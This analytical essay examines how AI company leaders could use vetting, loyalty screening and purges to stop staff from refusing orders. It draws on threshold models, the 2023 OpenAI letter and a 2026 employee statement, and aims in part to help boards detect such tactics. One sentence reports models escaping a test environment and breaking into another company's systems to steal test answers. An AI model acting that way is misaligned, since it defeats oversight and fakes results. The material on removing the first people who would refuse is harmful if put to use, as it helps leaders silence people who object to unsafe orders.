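# Loyalty screening, vetting and purges as ways to prevent staff resistance in AI companies

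## Why leaders depend on their staff, and how they can choose them

Leaders of an organisation use loyalty screening, vetting and purges to decide who may work there, who may access its most sensitive parts and who must leave. Governments, armies and companies all use some of these methods, often for ordinary reasons such as protecting valuable secrets from thieves and spies. Leaders can also use them when they expect their own employees to object to a plan. Nobody will refuse to carry out the plan if everyone who would have refused has already left, never joined or cannot access the relevant system.

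Leaders' dependence on staff is of particular interest in AI companies because a fairly small number of specialists build and run systems that may give great power to whoever directs them. Suppose the head of such a company wants to release a model without a safety test that the company has promised to run. An engineer has to change the release process, a colleague has to approve the change, and the people who normally run the test have to keep quiet. The head needs their cooperation even if the head's allies fill the board and the regulator never hears of the matter.

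Staff resistance means refusal, delay, disclosure, protest or resignation by employees who object to what their leaders want done. It can restrain leaders who have escaped every other check. The best-known example of its power in the AI industry is the letter in which most of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Staff resistance can also obstruct leaders who are right, and the staff are unelected too.

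### Orders and the people who carry them out

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, an essay from the early 1550s, the French judge Étienne de la Boétie argued that a tyrant stays in power through a chain of people who gain from his rule. Five or six have the ruler's ear, six hundred profit under those six, six thousand run provinces and finances under the six hundred, and a hundred thousand or even millions are tied to the tyrant through them. La Boétie did not think guards and weapons kept a tyrant safe, and wrote that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. He also thought that tyranny attracts people of "burning ambition or extraordinary avarice", so a ruler need not win over decent people if enough ambitious or greedy ones come forward.

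Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, built a theory on the same observation. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey or help, their skills and knowledge, their habits and beliefs about obedience, material resources, and the punishments available. All six depend on cooperation, including punishment, since somebody has to inflict it. Sharp added that rulers need more help when they want more detailed control.

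On this account, the effect of a refusal depends on how many people refuse, how many institutions join them and how much the ruler needs them. In a country, numbers matter most, but the leaders of an AI company can depend heavily on very few people. If only four people know how to restart a failed training run (the long computation that produces a model), two refusals matter a great deal. But Sharp also insisted that refusal must be widespread and must outlast the punishment for it. He warned that subjects who have no organisation of their own "can be dealt with one by one".

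The same dependence shapes what modern leaders dare to try. In an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued that a head of state who wants to escape constitutional limits usually cannot be brazen about it, because the helpers need a justification to rally behind. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out how its AI model Claude should behave, takes a similar view and calls the need for cooperation a "natural check" on illegitimate power. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such power requires and to refuse to help even Anthropic gain it, since AI could otherwise do the work of people who might have refused.

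Sharp's ruler has to govern the population that exists, whereas an employer chooses its staff and can keep choosing them. When the theory of consent is applied to companies, it therefore also has to account for how staff are chosen. Heads of state choose loyal people where they can, too. Davidson described how leaders who dismantle a democracy from within, as in Venezuela, fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists.

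### The vocabulary

Loyalty screening means sorting applicants or staff by whether the leadership can expect them to obey. Vetting means investigating a person's background, contacts and conduct before an employer grants a job or access. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. In a purge, leaders remove a set of people from their posts because they distrust them, whatever reason they give. Coup-proofing, a term from the study of dictatorships, covers the measures a ruler takes so that the armed forces and security services cannot or will not overthrow him. A company's leadership can take similar measures by making it impossible for objectors to block a decision, or by staffing the company with people who would not want to block it.

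The UN human rights office (OHCHR) distinguishes vetting from purging in *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2006), its guidance for countries coming out of war or dictatorship, where the police or the courts may still employ torturers. The guidance defines vetting as "assessing integrity to determine suitability for public employment", and it judges each person by their own conduct. Purges based on party or group membership remove people who did nothing wrong and miss culprits who never belonged to the group.

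### What a leader cannot see

Leaders who want obedient staff cannot tell who would refuse an objectionable order until someone gives one. If twenty of a company's hundred engineers would refuse to disable a safety test, all hundred would still do their ordinary work, because nothing in it troubles them. Even ten years of good performance reviews would not distinguish the twenty from the rest. Asking them directly does little good, since anyone afraid of losing their job has a reason to give the answer the leader wants.

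La Boétie describes a tyrant's favourites who study his tone and glance, anticipate his wishes, and "smile at everybody" while fearing everybody. Such a ruler can learn very little about what they really think, and the harsher he is, the less he can learn. Colleagues don't know one another's views either. On AXRP, Davidson recounted a tactic from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, in which coup plotters call the senior officers together and announce that everyone present has agreed. Nobody objects, because some of the officers support the coup and others are unsure what the rest think.

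Leaders have to guess how staff would act in a situation that has not arisen yet. They rely on signs such as who signed an open letter, who used to work for whom, or who asked an awkward question at a staff meeting.

Leaders can avoid guessing who will comply by keeping the staff they have and changing what happens to people who refuse. Bonuses, promotions and threats of dismissal all do this. Economists call such tools incentives, and contrast them with selection, which means choosing people by type, or the dispositions they bring with them. Incentives work only where the leadership can see what people do and controls something they want or fear. Sharp pointed out that punishment has no effect on people who choose not to be frightened by it, and that rulers need more than "grudging, outward forms of compliance". The second point matters especially in research, where a manager may be unable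 to tell reluctant effort from sincere effort.

A person who agrees with the leadership needs no watching, and will carry out orders that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its bonus scheme. To select such people, the leadership must judge correctly who agrees with it, but it cannot see who does. One act often serves as both selection and incentive. Dismissing an outspoken critic removes someone who disagrees and also changes the incentives of everyone who saw it happen.

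### Hiring, testing, access and removal

Leaders can reshape a workforce at four points, which differ mainly in how much leaders know and how much they have to explain.

Leaders have the most freedom to choose their staff when hiring, because rejected applicants are seldom owed a reason and have no access they could use to obstruct anything. But this is also when leaders know least about the people they are choosing. Applicants do partly select themselves, as La Boétie's courtiers did. Leaders can test both candidates and current employees, using methods that range from interviews and background investigations to monitoring and lie-detector examinations. Testing gives leaders information, but it also reveals to staff what the leaders are worried about.

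Access decisions determine which models, code, buildings or projects an employee can reach. An employee can keep their salary and title but lose every practical means of blocking an order. Companies routinely restrict access for security reasons, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell why someone's access has changed. Removal, whether by dismissal or by pressure to resign, is the most visible measure and often the most damaging to the organisation. The organisation loses the person's skill, and OHCHR warns that mass removals can create a pool of discontented former employees who work against the new order.

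An institution can also remove staff by making them reapply for their jobs. OHCHR distinguishes a review, in which serving staff stay unless a reviewing body shows that they are unfit, from a reappointment process, in which the institution closes and everyone applies for a post in its successor. Staff under review have a right to a hearing and an appeal, whereas applicants for reappointment must prove that they are fit and generally have neither right. OHCHR accepts reappointment only for institutions that are fundamentally dysfunctional, because it opens the way to arbitrary interference. A company that dissolves a team and invites its members to apply to a new one shifts the burden of proof in much the same way, and calling this a "reorganisation" attracts little attention.

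When leaders remove staff matters as much as how they do it. Once employees have refused an order, leaders know exactly who they are. But by then the order has stalled, the refusers can point to a public act, and colleagues, journalists and courts can ask whether any punishment is retaliation. If many people refused, leaders may need them too much to punish them at all. Leaders who act before a confrontation avoid these problems. Departures may come months apart, each with its own explanation, and replacements have time to learn the work. However, leaders must then predict who would refuse, so they will remove some people who would have obeyed and keep some who will not. Outsiders also have difficulty judging why people were removed, because no one has refused an order yet.

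### Telling security vetting from loyalty screening

Much vetting is meant to guard against what security specialists call the insider threat, the danger that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages, and has nothing to do with obedience. A single employee working for a foreign intelligence service could copy a model that was very expensive to train, so an AI company that did no vetting would be negligent. But vetting for security overlaps with vetting for obedience, because disclosure is a form of staff resistance and security departments exist partly to prevent leaks. An engineer who gives a journalist proof of a concealed safety failure, for example, is both resisting the company's leaders and leaking its information.

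The FBI offers examples from across the range. Its ordinary polygraph, or lie-detector test, is a form of security vetting. According to Defense One (2025), the examiner asks everyone about the same topics, including drug use, criminal records, contacts abroad and mishandling of secret material. An analyst then looks for signs of deception, and anyone whose result is inconclusive can retake the test the next day. The questions bear on whether a person might spy, sell secrets or lose them.

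Under Kash Patel, who became director in 2025, the FBI reportedly began asking senior employees, in interviews and on the polygraph, whether they had said anything negative about him. *FBI Employees Asked on Polygraph Whether They Have Cast Aspersions* excerpts the New York Times article with this account, in which the reporter Adam Goldman relied on two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. If the account is right, this was vetting for obedience, because criticizing Patel is not evidence of espionage. A lawsuit covered by Michigan Public (2025) similarly alleges that a member of the presidential transition team asked an FBI official named Driscoll, who was being considered for a more senior role, when he had started supporting President Trump and how he had voted. Driscoll declined to answer.

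In a third episode, the bureau began polygraph examinations in April 2025 to find the sources of leaks to the media, and a spokesperson cited the seriousness of the specific leaks (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). Any director would have looked for the source if those leaks exposed informants or investigations, but if they mostly embarrassed the director, the examinations were a search for critics.

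Four things help tell the cases apart: what the examiners ask, who decides, whether there is an appeal, and whether dissenters fare worse than others.

The easiest way to tell a security check from a loyalty test is to look at the questions. Questions about debts, foreign contacts and the handling of secrets suggest that the aim is security, while questions about votes, opinions of the leadership or willingness to follow a disputed order suggest that it is loyalty. The questions alone are not conclusive, because a leadership can apply a sound test selectively. Defense One reported, citing officials familiar with the matter, that Patel granted waivers to his liaison with Congress and his personal assistant after they did not clear the polygraph. A director may have good grounds for a waiver, but it would be hard to explain by security alone why a leader granted waivers to his own circle while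 testing everyone else more strictly.

That example raises the question of who decides. OHCHR recommends an independent commission whose senior members cannot be removed during the process, arguing that institutions have an interest in the outcome of their own reviews. At the FBI, accounts differ on who ordered polygraph tests. Director Patel told a Senate hearing in May 2026, "I don't order any polygraph tests", but the New York Times cited several people who said he had ordered them, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

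Under OHCHR's demanding standard for appeals, an employee should learn the case against them, see the relevant data, respond with a lawyer's help, receive reasons for the decision and be able to appeal to a court or another independent body. Security vetting cannot always meet this standard, because disclosing the evidence may expose a source. Private employers in the United States usually owe their staff far less, so the lack of an appeal is weaker evidence at a company than in a ministry. It is still fair to ask whether anyone outside the chain of command reviews the decision. Anthropic lists process, accountability and transparency as the things to examine when judging whether a use of power is legitimate, and those tests apply to personnel decisions as well as to governments.

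Finally, the pattern of results can reveal a loyalty screen even when every individual decision looks defensible. Imagine a company of 1,000 people, 50 of whom signed a letter criticising the leadership. After a new round of vetting, 40 people lose their access. If the vetting had nothing to do with the letter, about two of the 40 should be signatories, since signatories make up 5% of the staff. If twelve are, chance is a very poor explanation, because it would produce a result like that less than once in a hundred thousand rounds. There could still be an innocent reason if, for example, many signatories work in the team with the most sensitive work, where the checks are rightly strictest. The fair comparison is then within that team, between signatories and colleagues who had the same access and a similar record but did not sign.

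## How removing a few people can stop many from refusing

Leaders can get an order carried out without finding everyone who objects to it. Most employees who would refuse would rather not do so alone, so they watch their colleagues before deciding. If the few who would have refused first are already gone, the others may carry out the order while they wait for someone else to refuse.

### Thresholds

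In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the American sociologist Granovetter modeled how many people in a group will act when each waits for others to act first. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the person begins to see more benefit than cost in joining. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured colleagues, because striking with only a few others is dangerous for someone who is easy to dismiss. An engineer whose visa depends on the job is in a similar position.

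Granovetter's main illustration is a crowd of 100 people. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and the two of them bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to follow a single rioter, so the riot ends there.

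Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below x, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). People stop joining when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

Suppose a company's leaders order its 100 staff to disable a safety test. Ten employees will refuse whatever anyone else does. Another 10 will refuse once 5 colleagues have, 20 more once 15 have, and the remaining 60 once 30 have. The first 10 refusals lead the second group to refuse, which brings the total to 20. The group of 20 then refuses, which brings it to 40, and so the remaining 60 refuse too. The table shows the running total of refusals and how it changes if the leaders dismiss some of the first 10 before giving the order.

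| Dismissed beforehand | Refuse unprompted | After those with threshold 5 decide | After those with threshold 15 decide | After those with threshold 30 decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Five of the first ten | 5 | 15 | 35 | 95 |
| Six of the first ten | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Dismissing five of the 100 people achieves almost nothing, because the 95 who remain all still refuse. After a sixth dismissal, only four people refuse. The other 90 carry out the order, though they disapprove of it as much as before.

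### Why leaders cannot count on it

Leaders who cannot see staff members' thresholds cannot know that they need to remove six people. They face a full revolt if they stop at five, but if they happen to stop at six, they may conclude that nearly everyone agreed with them. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

Leaders also have to pick the right people to dismiss. In the example, dismissing any six of the twenty employees with the lowest thresholds would stop refusal at 14 people or fewer. But six employees chosen at random from the 100 would all be among those twenty only about once in 31,000 tries. If leaders instead dismissed thirty of the sixty employees with the highest thresholds, the remaining seventy would all still refuse. Outward signs of dissent can therefore be very useful to leaders, even though they are unreliable.

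Real thresholds will not fall into four distinct groups, but smoother distributions also produce jumps in participation. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds formed a bell curve around an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As it increased, the final number of participants rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

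Chance and friendship also affect how many people join. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, more than half of them will have one rioter or none. Two project teams in the same company could therefore react to the same order in opposite ways. In another of Granovetter's examples, someone with a threshold of 50% sees 48 out of 100 people taking part and would normally hold back. But if 15 of their 20 friends in the crowd have joined, and each friend counts double, the share they perceive is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and they join.

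Hiring can work like removal. If six of the ten people who would refuse unprompted leave for better jobs, and the company replaces them with people whose threshold is 30, refusal again stops at four, even though the leaders have dismissed no one. Growth alone can have a similar effect if staff respond to the proportion of colleagues who are refusing, but it has much less effect if they respond to the number. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) draws this distinction when comparing groups of different sizes. If the thresholds in the example are percentages and the company hires 33 people who would never refuse, the original 100 all still refuse. With 34 such hires, refusal stops at 20, because 20 people out of 134 are just under the 15% needed for anyone else to join.

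### Silence that looks like consent

Granovetter took people's preferences as given and asked how they combine. The economist Timur Kuran added that people hide them. He wrote *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including the revolutionaries. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

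Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, in which people publicly state views they don't privately hold, out of fear or for advantage. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of going against their own opinion. While the opposition looks weak, even people who hate the government find it safer to praise it, and so they mislead the government, outside observers and one another. Then a minor event prompts a few of them to speak out, which makes the opposition look a little stronger, and people who were slightly more afraid join in.

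In one of Kuran's numerical cases, nobody openly opposes the government at the start. Everyone ends up in opposition if people come to believe that more than 20% of the population support it, and everyone ends up silent if they come to believe that fewer do. Nobody's private opinion has to change for this to happen. Kuran also concluded that growing discontent cannot start a revolt by itself, because protesting only makes miserable people more miserable if they expect to protest alone.

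When a company's staff raise no objections, most of them may agree with the leadership, or they may be so close to revolt that one awkward staff meeting could start it.

### People whom nobody can replace

A refusal does not need to spread if only the people refusing can do the work. Kuran allowed for something similar by giving some people more weight than others. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential share of the population can carry out a revolution.

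In a company, some employees' refusals can matter far more than others'. Suppose releasing a model requires digital signatures from two of three engineers. If two refuse, the release stops, even if the other 97 employees are eager to go ahead. Dismissing the two does not produce the missing signature, so the leaders must first give someone else the authority to sign. If the work depends on knowledge that only the people who refuse have, the leaders must wait until someone else has learned it.

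Leaders may lose little by dismissing the person who would have started a cascade of refusals, since that person may be a junior employee whose tasks anyone could take over. But dismissing the only people who understand a training system could halt the project the leaders wanted to protect, so they may need to prepare replacements first. Boards that worry about staff losing their power to refuse therefore have reason to check who has been given whose permissions, as well as who has left. The evidence will often be ambiguous, because a well-run company trains deputies anyway in case key people fall ill or resign.

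### Evidence on tipping points

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler point out in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that researchers cannot use data on past episodes of sudden social change to identify which models can predict such change. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments, in which they can set the size of the dissenting group.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they did not. Participants saw only their own pair's choices and did not know how large the group was, yet every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who pushed a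 different name.

The experiment had five trials, each with one group in which confederates made up less than 25% and another in which they made up at least 25%. In the groups below 25%, an average of 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the last round. In the groups at 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% had adopted it, and a group with 31% reached full agreement. The largest minority that failed to spread the new name made up 21% of its group. In one trial, the group that succeeded had just one more confederate than the group that failed.

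That last result is the experiment's closest parallel to the sixth dismissal. The 25% figure does not carry over to companies, and Centola and colleagues warn that it is not universal. Their participants had no stake in either name, faced no threats from an employer, and earned money by agreeing with whoever they met next. In the safety test example, five people refusing was enough to lead everyone else to refuse, because ten of their colleagues would refuse once five others had.

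Computer simulations by Macy and Evtushenko give reason to doubt that removing first movers works reliably. In Granovetter's model, people act exactly at their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of about 3%. They used groups of 100 whose thresholds followed the bell curve at its critical spread. With exact thresholds, only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. With the small errors, all of them did within about 25 rounds, and groups of 1,000 did so within ten. Some groups with too few instigators started anyway because somebody acted on impulse.

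An impulsive refusal could undo the six dismissals. Four people are refusing, and ten more are waiting for a fifth. If one of the sixty most cautious employees loses patience and refuses, the ten join, bringing the total to 15, and soon all 94 are refusing. Someone is more likely to do this in a larger company. In simulated groups of ten, outcomes stayed hard to predict even when people sometimes acted on impulse, so removals may do most to prevent refusal in a small team. However, the simulated people could refuse on impulse and then change their minds without being punished, whereas a company can suspend an impulsive refuser before anyone else hears about it.

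### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday, employees were signing a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people had signed at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* recorded more than 650 signatures by 11:45 that morning, more than 700 by early afternoon and more than 737 by seven in the evening. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff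 revolt* (2023). One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped to remove Altman. The board gave in within days.

The rising count of signatures looks like a cascade, though part of the rise may only reflect when people woke up and read the letter. About two-thirds of the staff had signed before journalists began counting, so the counts don't cover the early stage, when a few first signers could have been decisive.

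Signing was also unusually safe. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and the head of Salesforce offered to match their pay. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of losing so much talent ended the crisis. Staying silent could lose employees money. According to an earlier Fortune article (2023), they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was "as good as dead" without Altman.

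Nobody had to act on the threat, and some employees may never have meant to. Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* reports that Microsoft's offer was verbal and not legally binding. A former employee told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

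There are also signs of preference falsification. A contributor to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, described employees who did not fully support the letter but signed under "overwhelming pressure". The contributor guessed they were a minority, but added that people who sign out of fear are unlikely to admit it to someone they barely know. Because 97% of the staff signed, anyone who didn't would have been easy to notice.

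The episode is strong evidence that a board with full legal authority cannot hold out against a workforce that is ready to leave together, but much weaker evidence that staff would restrain a chief executive. The signatories had the dismissed chief executive, most of the senior managers and the biggest investor on their side, and their own savings depended on winning. An engineer who refuses a chief executive's order to skip a safety test could have all of these against them.

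### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow development. They did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

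In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that evening, when it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi compared slightly later counts from the first evening with LinkedIn headcounts and found that 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind.

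The fall from 97% of OpenAI's staff in 2023 to 3.3% in 2026 does not show that staff became far less willing to act together. The 2026 figure is from the day the statement appeared, and nobody's shares or job depended on signing it. The workforce had also changed almost completely. LinkedIn listed about 10,500 people at OpenAI, so even if all 770 employees from November 2023 had stayed, they would have made up about 7% of the total.

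The statement is also a poor test of who would refuse an order, because company leaders supported it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying in a podcast interview that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development". The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

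Employees took on more risk in an earlier 2026 letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their own employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon. Even signing such a letter demands less of an employee than refusing work, because a signature takes a minute and doesn't interrupt their projects, whereas an engineer who refuses a task has to keep refusing it day after day.

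"Pacing the Frontier" changed what employees know about one another. Anyone at Anthropic who had privately worried about the speed of development could now see that more than 500 colleagues had put their names to a similar concern. In Kuran's terms, their estimate of the opposition's size had gone up. People could also sign anonymously, and 267 of the 1,134 on the saved copy did so. Anonymous signatures add to the total that hesitant colleagues see without revealing to the leadership whom to watch.

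### When a purge backfires

In the 100-person example, dismissing six people left everyone else's threshold unchanged, but in practice the remaining staff will react. Suppose the dismissals anger them, and each now needs one fewer colleague to refuse first. Four people refuse unprompted, the next ten now need only 4 others to refuse first, the next twenty need 14 and the last sixty need 29. All 94 refuse, so the purge fails to prevent the refusal. Fear can have the opposite effect. If the leaders dismiss only five people but everyone else's threshold rises by one, nobody refuses, because even those who would have gone first are now waiting for somebody else. Allegations of such a chilling effect arose at OpenAI in 2026.

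Whether the remaining staff keep quiet or resist probably depends on what they expect to gain by obeying. In Kuran's model, people stay on the government's side partly because it rewards them for doing so, and open opposition becomes more attractive when those rewards shrink. Staff who expect to be dismissed next, however well they behave, have much less to lose by resisting than staff who believe the dismissals are over. A leader cannot use Kuran's theory to predict which of these a given workforce will believe.

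A visible purge also gives employees a common moment to act. Some may have been unhappy for months, each waiting for a day when others would act too. OpenAI's board removed one person on a Friday and faced a staff revolt by Monday, though that person was a popular chief executive rather than a dissenter.

Voluntary departures can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", resigned publicly in 2026, two colleagues who still worked there publicly confirmed some of his claims. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Both held senior research posts, so they may have had less to fear than most staff. Leaders can avoid prompting such public support by letting people go quietly, one at a time, which is one reason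 the timing of purges matters to rulers, though a departure that nobody notices also doesn't frighten the staff who remain.

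## Hiring people who already agree

Leaders who hire only people who agree with them don't have to explain dismissals or look for first movers. In the 100-person company, the ten engineers who would have refused unprompted would never have been hired.

Whether hiring people who already agree prevents resistance depends largely on what the employer asks them to agree with. One applicant may believe in an AI company's stated mission of building safe systems, while another believes that its chief executive should have the last word. Both will run a safety test as long as the chief executive wants it run, but the first may refuse an order to skip it.

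### Selecting at the door

The most direct method is to ask applicants what they believe or have them swear an oath. Both rely on honesty, so they tend to exclude people who won't say something they don't mean. In 1950 the regents of the University of California dismissed 31 academics who had refused to sign an anti-Communist oath, without accusing any of them of being Communists. A Communist willing to lie could have signed and stayed. Some oaths can also protect employees who refuse orders. US federal employees swear to support and defend the Constitution, not the president, which gives them grounds to reject an unlawful order.

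Leaders can learn more about candidates from people they already trust. An employee who recommends a friend may know what the friend says in private, and will look foolish if the friend causes trouble. Rulers who recruit officers from their own family or ethnic group rely on similar ties. But a team of friends who dislike an order may refuse it more readily than a team of strangers, because people may give extra weight to what their friends do, as they did in Granovetter's example.

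Some leaders can openly appoint their supporters. In the US federal government, political appointees held about 0.24% of positions between 1997 and 2019 and had no job protection. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched personnel records with voter registrations for almost two million federal employees in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023). Appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The share of Democrats among career civil servants barely changed when the presidency passed from one party to the other.

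Applicants can also sort themselves. Suppose 200 engineers are qualified for a job on a military project, and half of them have doubts about such work. If the advertisement describes the project plainly, perhaps 50 of the 100 willing engineers apply, but only 10 of the doubters. Doubters then make up a sixth of the applicants instead of half, although the company has not rejected anyone. A plain description is also honest, and it helps both sides by making it less likely that a pacifist joins a weapons team by mistake.

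### How organisations become uniform

Benjamin Schneider, an American organisational psychologist, argued in 1987 that this kind of sorting happens in organisations generally. In his attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply to places that seem to suit them, managers hire people who resemble the existing staff, and those who don't fit leave. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) quotes his claim that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior".

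Small differences in who leaves and who is hired can shrink a group of employees even if no manager decides to get rid of them. A company might start with 50 cautious researchers and 50 who want to move fast. If a fifth of the cautious ones and a tenth of the others leave each year, and a third of the replacements are cautious, the company will have about 32 cautious researchers after five years and about 25 after ten, and the number will eventually settle at 20.

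Some parts of the model have better evidence than others. In *Do People Make the Place?*, an early test, participants received job offers from two organisations and accepted the one they found more attractive. The people drawn to each organisation differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which is only weak support for the idea that people are attracted to organisations whose members are like them. Later research has given more support to the claim that organisations grow more uniform over time.

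If Schneider was right, a uniform workforce is poor evidence that anyone has screened it for loyalty. Boards still have reason to watch for a drift toward uniformity, because the company loses the people who would have been the first to refuse, even if nobody intended that.

### When praise is informative

Suppose a leader has 100 candidates, 50 of whom would obey a disputed order. If 40 of the obedient candidates write a statement of support and only 10 of the others do, a candidate picked at random from those who wrote one has an 80% chance of being obedient. Once everyone knows that the leader rewards such statements, all 100 write one, and the chance falls to 50%, the same as picking at random from all the candidates.

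A statement remains useful as evidence of loyalty if making it harms a disloyal person more than a loyal one. The political scientist Victor Shih applied this idea to flattery in China in a 2008 study, and Zeng explains Shih's reasoning in *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China*. After Mao's death the Communist Party discouraged cults of personality, so an official who praised a leader effusively looked like a boot-licker. The flatterer would also struggle to join a rival faction if the leader fell. Losing that option harms officials who might switch factions much more than those who intend to stay with the leader anyway.

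Shih tested this with provincial newspapers, whose content provincial leaders closely supervise. He counted how often papers in 22 provinces repeated party leader Jiang Zemin's slogan, the "Three Represents", between 2000 and 2004. Papers in provinces run by Jiang's protégés repeated it more.

Zeng then repeated the exercise for 30 provinces from 2005 to 2012, using the slogans of both Jiang and his successor, Hu Jintao. This time, provinces where one of the two top officials was a protégé of Hu published fewer articles about Hu's "Scientific Outlook of Development" than provinces with no such tie, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Zeng suggests that Hu's protégés had other ways to show loyalty, such as their votes in the party's Central Committee, while officials without connections had few chances to win his favour. Hu also launched his campaign near the beginning of his term, whereas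 Jiang launched his near the end, when newcomers had little to gain from him.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. The effect for Hu's protégés was not statistically significant when Zeng counted how many of the two officials had ties to him, and a comparison of two leaders cannot show that timing made the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that the same public praise can come from a trusted follower under one leader and an ambitious outsider under the next. A chief executive likewise cannot be sure whether enthusiastic posts on the company's internal forum come from loyal employees or from people seeking advancement.

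### Who takes on distasteful work

Leaders may not need people who agree with them if they can find people who badly need a promotion. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel studied who joined Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of kidnapping, torture and murder under Argentina's last dictatorship. Their data cover 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion.

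The army had an "up-or-out" system, in which officers who repeatedly missed promotion had to retire. Graduates with poor results were less likely to receive the advanced training that led to senior posts, so their careers tended to stall early. They could stand out in the secret police because successful officers had little reason to compete for that work.

An otherwise average infantry officer who graduated at the top of the class had a predicted 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion, compared with 9% for one who graduated at the bottom. These estimates are fairly imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2% to 4% and 5% to 14%. Scharpf and Gläßel also found that battalion members stayed in the army an average of 16 months longer than officers from the same cohort with similar results, and retired at higher ranks. Within the battalion, weaker graduates were more likely to start in the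 department that carried out the kidnappings.

Even at the bottom of the class, about nine in ten officers never served in the unit, so poor grades alone predict very little about any one officer. The records also list who served but not who asked to. Officers could state a preference for the battalion each year, but the general staff decided. Beliefs may have mattered too, since officers who had trained under earlier military governments were more likely to join. Scharpf and Gläßel have since written a book that adds cases from Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and The Gambia, and *The secret police playbook* presents its findings as a challenge to the assumption that true believers fill such organisations.

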